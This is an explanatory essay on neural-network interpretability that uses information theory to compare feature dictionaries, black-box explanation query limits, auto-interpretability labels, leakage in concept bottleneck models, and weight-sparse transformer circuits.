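| Situation | Features in the dictionary | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| A and B independent | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
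| A and B together 9% of the time | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| A and B together 9% of the time | only A, only B, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |
| birds are animals | bird, other animal | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| birds are animals | animal, and bird only if animal | 0.30 | 0.922 |

A rule that rewards only sparsity always adds the feature for "both", even when A and B are unrelated. Large dictionaries do split features this way, and one study found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Description length favours the extra feature only when A and B occur together often enough to justify it. It also favours the hierarchy of animals and birds, which a sparsity-only rule never does.

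Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose only among codes in which people can understand each feature without considering the others. This requirement rules out decoders that combine features in complicated ways, so it accounts for part of the readability. They don't claim that the shortest code is always readable.

A code's error and length don't determine what information it preserves. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two equally sparse codes can have the same reconstruction error but keep different facts readable by a linear decoder. On GPT-2, an added training term reduced the damage to linear decoders by about 11% with no loss of reconstruction quality. In a test on another model, the term brought no improvement when the decoders could use only a few features, which is closer to how a person would read the features.

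"Short" can also mean different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity, and note that these can rank explanations differently. They treat simplicity as one of several virtues, along with accuracy and success on new data. They also cite two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other; the shorter of two such explanations isn't necessarily the true one.

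### How many questions an explanation takes

A good explanation may exist but be hard to find. LIME and KernelSHAP, two popular explanation methods, treat the model as a black box. They hide random parts of an input, record the output, repeat this many times and fit a weighted sum to the results. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) analyses this procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the list of important features, and each query to the model provides a little information about it.

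If k of d features are important and every combination is equally likely, naming them takes

log₂ C(d,k) bits,

where C(d,k) is the number of combinations. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 features from 100, so the list takes about 26.2 bits. At 0.1 bit per query, collecting that much information takes at least 262 queries. With 100 queries, which supply at most 10 bits, a standard result called Fano's inequality puts the chance of a wrong list at 58% or more, however cleverly the method analyses the answers.

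For a model that behaves like a weighted sum plus Gaussian noise, a query supplies at most

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

A rate of 0.1 bit corresponds to a signal with about 15% of the variance of the noise. Most networks always produce the same output for the same input, so their "noise" is mainly the part of the output that a weighted sum can't fit. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this part as Gaussian, which they describe as the worst case. Each query to a real network might therefore provide more information than the formula allows, so the true minimum number of queries could be lower.

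Tests of the theory used simulated models with 12 features, two of them important. An exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to find the important pair at about the predicted number of queries. Procedures modelled on LIME and KernelSHAP needed more queries, so part of their unreliability comes from the methods and not from a shortage of information.

Finer explanations need more queries. Naming 5 pixels out of 10,000 takes 59.5 bits, which requires at least 596 queries at the same rate. The number of queries needed rises faster when dividing the picture into smaller regions makes the important area cover more of them. In a test with 300 queries, a simulated model responded only to the face in a photograph of an astronaut. The method located the face well when it divided the picture into far fewer than 150 regions, but failed as the number of regions approached 300.

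The limit applies to finding the complete list through queries alone. A partly correct list takes fewer bits, and a method that can inspect the weights doesn't have to rely on queries.

### Labels that fit many features

Even a correct explanation can be too vague to identify what it describes. Developers often ask a language model to label each feature of a sparse autoencoder with a short phrase. Suppose the autoencoder has 1,024 features and each label applies to four of them. Identifying a feature takes 10 bits, but one of 256 labels supplies only 8, so 2 more bits are needed.

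McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how well labels identify features in a public set of 722 features from two language models. Experts had labelled the features by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. On average, a label supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature (70%), which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, but didn't test this.

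The usual scoring method can't detect the problem. A judge, normally another language model, uses the label to predict which texts will activate the feature. If two features fire on the same texts and share a label, they get the same score, which can be high.

The 70% figure overstates the confusion somewhat, because it ignores which layer each feature is in. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers. If they were spread evenly, a reader who knew the layer would have five or six candidates instead of 101, and the uncertainty would fall from 6.7 bits to about 2.5.

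A perfect score wouldn't show that the labels are any good, either. Serial numbers such as "feature 417" would supply all 10 bits in the first example and explain nothing. In McCann's proposed alternative, the judge uses a label to tell a text that activates the feature from one that activates a similar feature. A judge given a serial number would do no better than chance, and neither would a judge given "plural nouns" if that label fitted both features equally well. McCann has not yet tried the test on real labels.

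### Whether fewer bits make a model easier to understand

There is little evidence from people on whether information measures pick out good explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations automatically, and they still call tests with people the gold standard for whether explanations help. The most direct tests of explanations chosen by information measures come from the inventors of two such methods, L2X and VIBI, who asked people to guess a model's output from a few selected words.

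Chen and colleagues' result looks strong. People who saw the ten words L2X selected from a film review agreed with the model for 84.4% of 500 reviews. With a different model and a single selected sentence, agreement was 77.4%.

Bang and colleagues showed people five words instead of ten and let them answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral". For each method, the table compares how often people agreed with the model and how often the method's substitute model, which imitates the original, agreed with it. The saliency map ranks words by how strongly small changes to them affect the output.

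| Method | Substitute model's agreement | People's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 75.6% | 33.8% |
| VIBI | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| L2X | 73.8% | 35.6% |
| Saliency map | 41.9% | 34.2% |

The method with the best substitute model gave the worst results with people, though the bottom three methods are too close to rank reliably with only 100 reviews each. VIBI did best, which is some evidence for penalizing explanations for each bit of information they carry. But the model being explained always output "positive" or "negative", so people guessing at random between the two would have agreed with it about half the time.

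L2X's fall from 84.4% to 35.6% shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Bang and colleagues used fewer words and a different model. They also counted a "neutral" answer as a miss, whereas Chen and colleagues counted reviews judged neutral as neither positive nor negative.

Neither test shows that people understood the model. A person can guess whether a review is favourable without knowing anything about the network, and Bang and colleagues used only reviews that the network had classified correctly. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 83.3% for people who read the whole review, so the ten words were about as useful as the full text for guessing the answer. In a stricter test, people would predict the model's mistakes or its response to a changed review. Neither study varied the number of bits while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show that shorter explanations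 are easier to understand.

Bang and colleagues also asked 16 graduate students to rate explanations of a digit classifier from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.53 and L2X 1.94, but a saliency map, which has no information-theoretic objective, averaged 3.45. Ratings are weaker evidence than predictions, because people are poor judges of explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cite findings that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

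Research on memory gives another reason to doubt that information measures pick out good explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* scores highlighted words by the share of uncertainty about the label that they remove. It limits explanations to between three and nine words, citing estimates that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, or perhaps only three to five. Those limits are measured in items rather than bits. Five random digits carry about 17 bits, and five words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry about 66, but each list is five items to someone who knows the words.

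## How much accuracy transparent networks give up

Building a network to be readable, rather than explaining it after training, can lower its accuracy because the design restricts what the network can compute. Readable models for tabular data often lose little accuracy, but images, text and code are harder. For these, researchers have measured the loss mainly in networks that predict named concepts before predicting a label and in networks with very few connections.

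### The limit set by a list of concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the label from those concepts. A person can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

The loss of accuracy varies widely between data sets. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared basic concept models with a black box that learnt only the labels. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the black box was right 91.9% of the time and the concept models between 63.9% and 70.8%. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the black box reached 89.3% and the concept models between 83.6% and 87.6%.

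Part of this cost follows from the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the input to the concept layer, C the concepts and Ŷ the predicted label. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state the limit as

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;Z).

The first inequality holds because the network computes Ŷ from C, and the second because it computes C from Z. Information about the label that the concepts leave out can't reappear in the prediction.

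Suppose a photograph always determines which of eight equally common species it shows, so that I(Y;Z) is 3 bits. Two yes-or-no concepts divide the species into four pairs but don't distinguish the two species in a pair, so I(Y;C) is 2 bits, and a predictor that uses only these concepts can be right at most half the time. The prediction may carry even less information about the label than the concepts do, for example if the label depends on whether exactly one of the two concepts is present and the predictor is linear.

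*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. On the CUB bird dataset, a model restricted to only 22 concepts was right 47.6% of the time.

### Leakage

This limit does not apply to many concept models, because their concepts are scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. In the example with eight species, the score for black wings might be 0.96 for one member of a pair and 0.98 for the other, with 0.02 and 0.04 for species without black wings. Every score correctly indicates whether the wings are black, but later layers can use the small differences to identify the species every time. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the scores carry 3 bits about the label even though the true concepts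 carry only 2.

This extra information is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for grade also encodes whether it has spread, a doctor can't tell why the model chose a treatment, and correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

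They measure leakage for each concept by comparing its predicted score ĉ with its true value c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y)).

In the example, the score for black wings carries 2 bits about the species, the true answer carries 1 and H(Y) is 3 bits, so the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is 0.33. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to what pairs of concepts reveal about each other. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead considers all the concepts together:

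I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This is 1 bit in the example, because the true concepts leave two possible species and the scores determine which one it is. The joint measure can also detect extra information that is available only from two scores together, which CTL would miss.

Leakage doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on a synthetic data set, both about 99% accurate on concepts and on labels. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model performed as well as a predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

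A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for another design, ECBM. ECBM's score is so low only because it predicts the label directly from the image instead of from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. One model in that work had 500 unnamed units alongside its 22 named concepts, and an extra training term rewarded it for predicting the right label when all the concepts had their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy on CUB, almost 26 points more than the model restricted to the concepts. It predicted the concepts nearly as well as that model did, and correcting those predictions improved its answers. For each species, the five largest weights in the final step were mostly the same in the two models.

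These results show that interventions can be useful despite leakage. They don't show what the 500 unnamed units encode, although the extra accuracy must come through those units. The five largest weights are weak evidence about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones.

### Penalising what the concepts keep

Galliamov and colleagues tried to reduce leakage with an information bottleneck on the concept layer. For an input X and internal representation Z, they maximise

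I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C).

The first two terms reward concepts that reflect the representation and predict the label, and the last penalises the information that concepts carry about the input. The table gives accuracy for a model that used soft scores and learnt concepts and labels together, with the version of the penalty that estimates I(X;C) directly. The third data set, aPY, contains more varied images.

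| Data set | Black box, labels | Labels, before and after | Concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.9% | 70.8% and 72.6% | 95.6% and 95.8% |
| AwA2 | 89.3% | 87.6% and 87.4% | 97.9% and 98.0% |
| aPY | 86.6% | 79.7% and 86.0% | 96.7% and 96.8% |

The penalty nearly closed the accuracy gap on aPY, but the best concept model on CUB still reached only 77.8% accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on seven kinds of concept model. Label accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons on CUB. On AwA2, label accuracy rose in six, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, while concept accuracy fell in 12.

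Compression may not have caused the gains. Galliamov and colleagues found that their basic concept models sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised ones did. They also tried six values of β, with inconclusive results, and settled on 0.5. At that value, the last term subtracts half a bit for each leaked bit about the label, but the leak can add a full bit to I(C;Y), so it still improves the objective. The penalty can discourage irrelevant detail, such as the lighting in a photograph, but not the label information that restores accuracy.

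Their own leakage scores did fall with the penalty. On CUB, the oracle impurity score of the model in the table dropped from 4.7 to 2.0. This score measures how well each predicted concept reveals the others, so it misses extra information about the label. Parisini and colleagues also found that the score is often well above zero for models that can't leak, and varies a lot between repeated measurements of the same model.

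A bottleneck can also shape explanations that don't use a fixed list of concepts. DIB-X, an image classifier from 2024, learns explanations that retain little of the image but enough to predict the label. It can also use expert knowledge as a prior explanation. Its developers reported better explanations and better classification on handwritten digits and two sets of marine-monitoring data. These results favour the bottleneck view, but the tasks were narrow.

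### Restoring accuracy with a residual

Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They keep a readable predictor F, which uses only the concepts, and add a second part r, the residual, which can use everything in Z:

output = F(C) + r(Z).

If F and the residual were trained together, the residual might learn the task first, and F might contribute little to the predictions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore train F on a loss that doesn't depend on the residual. The residual then learns to correct F's predictions, but its training can't change F. This condition, called isolation, lets a user switch off the residual and recover exactly the concept model that training F alone would have produced.

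A second condition, consistency, requires that changing a concept has the same effect on the full model's output as on F's. Suppose F scores "apple" 2 points above "pear", but the residual adds 5 points to "pear", so the full model answers "pear". If correcting the concept "round" lowers F's score for "apple" by half a point, it also lowers the full model's score for "apple" by half a point. A user can predict the effect of the correction, but the concepts don't explain why the model answered "pear".

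They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concept model, which had no residual, had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model, so its loss was more than 3.3 bits per token higher. Adding an isolated residual closed most of the gap, and switching it off brought the perplexity back to roughly the level of the concept model.

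So the accuracy comes back through a part that nobody has explained, as the data-processing inequality implies it must if the concepts lack the information. Still, unlike an unrestricted residual, the isolated and consistent design lets a user measure how much each prediction depends on the unexplained part. It also preserves more of the concepts' influence. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had about a third of the effect it had in the pure concept model, and the isolated and consistent design roughly doubled that.

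Naming a network's concepts doesn't guarantee that a person can follow them. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 supervised concepts, and found that its predictions depended on about 500 of them. Keeping only 16 made the predictions worse. The names can also mislead, especially when another model supplies the labels. Three vision-language models often ranked images incorrectly by how red they were, and two of them could change their answer when the images were swapped.

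### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed connections instead of naming concepts. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so sparsity should discourage superposition.

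To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the network must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with all other units held at their average activations. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

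The sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks with the same pretraining loss (the average loss on ordinary code). In a network of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Larger networks improved this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both the loss and the size of the circuits fell.

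Some circuits were small enough to describe completely. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full network failed in this way, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

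### Fewer connections but more bits

A network with fewer connections doesn't necessarily have a shorter description, because the description must also include the connections' locations. Gao and colleagues estimate that locating L₀ nonzero weights among N places takes roughly L₀ log N bits. A more exact count is log₂ C(N,L₀), the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the places. The table uses this count for three invented networks and allows 4 bits for the value of each nonzero weight.

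| Possible places | Nonzero weights | Bits for locations | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 million | none | 12 million | 12 million |
| 10 million | 1 million | 4.7 million | 4 million | 8.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 11.4 million | 4 million | 15.4 million |

The last network has a third as many connections as the first but takes more bits to describe. It has the same number of connections as the second, but they are spread over 100 times as many possible places, which allows more possible functions and leaves fewer connections per neuron. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues' larger networks could become both more accurate and more readable. A cleverer code might shorten the description by exploiting patterns in the locations, but the example shows that a network can become more readable while a straightforward description of it gets longer.

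### Are the small circuits faithful?

Circuit size measures how little of a network is enough for a task, but the network may normally work differently. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model never learnt.

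In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would continue sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The task is nonsense, but the search found about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Freezing the rest of a network changes the remaining computation, so a search can select nodes that happen to give the desired answer.

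Circuits for a real task could be misleading too. The task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and the search used only sentences about two people of different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. Some nodes also changed their role once the rest of the network was frozen.

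Drori set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their averages, which may give more faithful circuits but larger ones. The objection therefore applies more to the search method than to sparse training. Gao and colleagues had also found that deleting a circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on its task. This shows that the circuit's nodes are necessary, but not that they work the same way in the full network as in isolation.

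### Reading weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero at a time, without choosing a task first, and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules, as Python functions, to predict where each weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

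Each rule was tested by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text and keep working on new text.

| Network | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
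| Drori, sparse | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Sparsity clearly helped, but about 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse network still had no reliable rule. The true share of readable weights could be higher, since the rules can describe nearby words but can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules.

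Even a perfect rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes or how it combines with others. A person could have a correct rule for every weight and still not know how the network distinguishes a nested list from a flat one.

### Which costs could fall

If a model uses only its concepts, the choice of concept list sets the limit on its accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same point about designs that replace concept scores with richer representations, which can raise accuracy but tend to increase leakage. Better lists can raise the accuracy limit, but they take work to produce, and for language even 623 concepts left a very large gap.

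The main drawback of sparse transformers is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of the same ability, both to train and to run. A developer with a fixed budget would get a much less capable model. Gao and colleagues have also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect better training methods to reduce the computation needed, partly because many neurons now go unused, but they doubt that scattered connections will ever be as efficient as dense ones. More complex behaviour may also need circuits too large for anyone to read.

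Using a sparse network to interpret a dense one may sacrifice less than replacing the dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model loses no accuracy this way, but the explanation is only as faithful as the translation.

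Other researchers hope to avoid sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for readable units in the weights of already trained dense models, to avoid the extra computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. If that holds widely, some of the accuracy now given up for transparency is lost because current methods don't use structure that dense networks already have.
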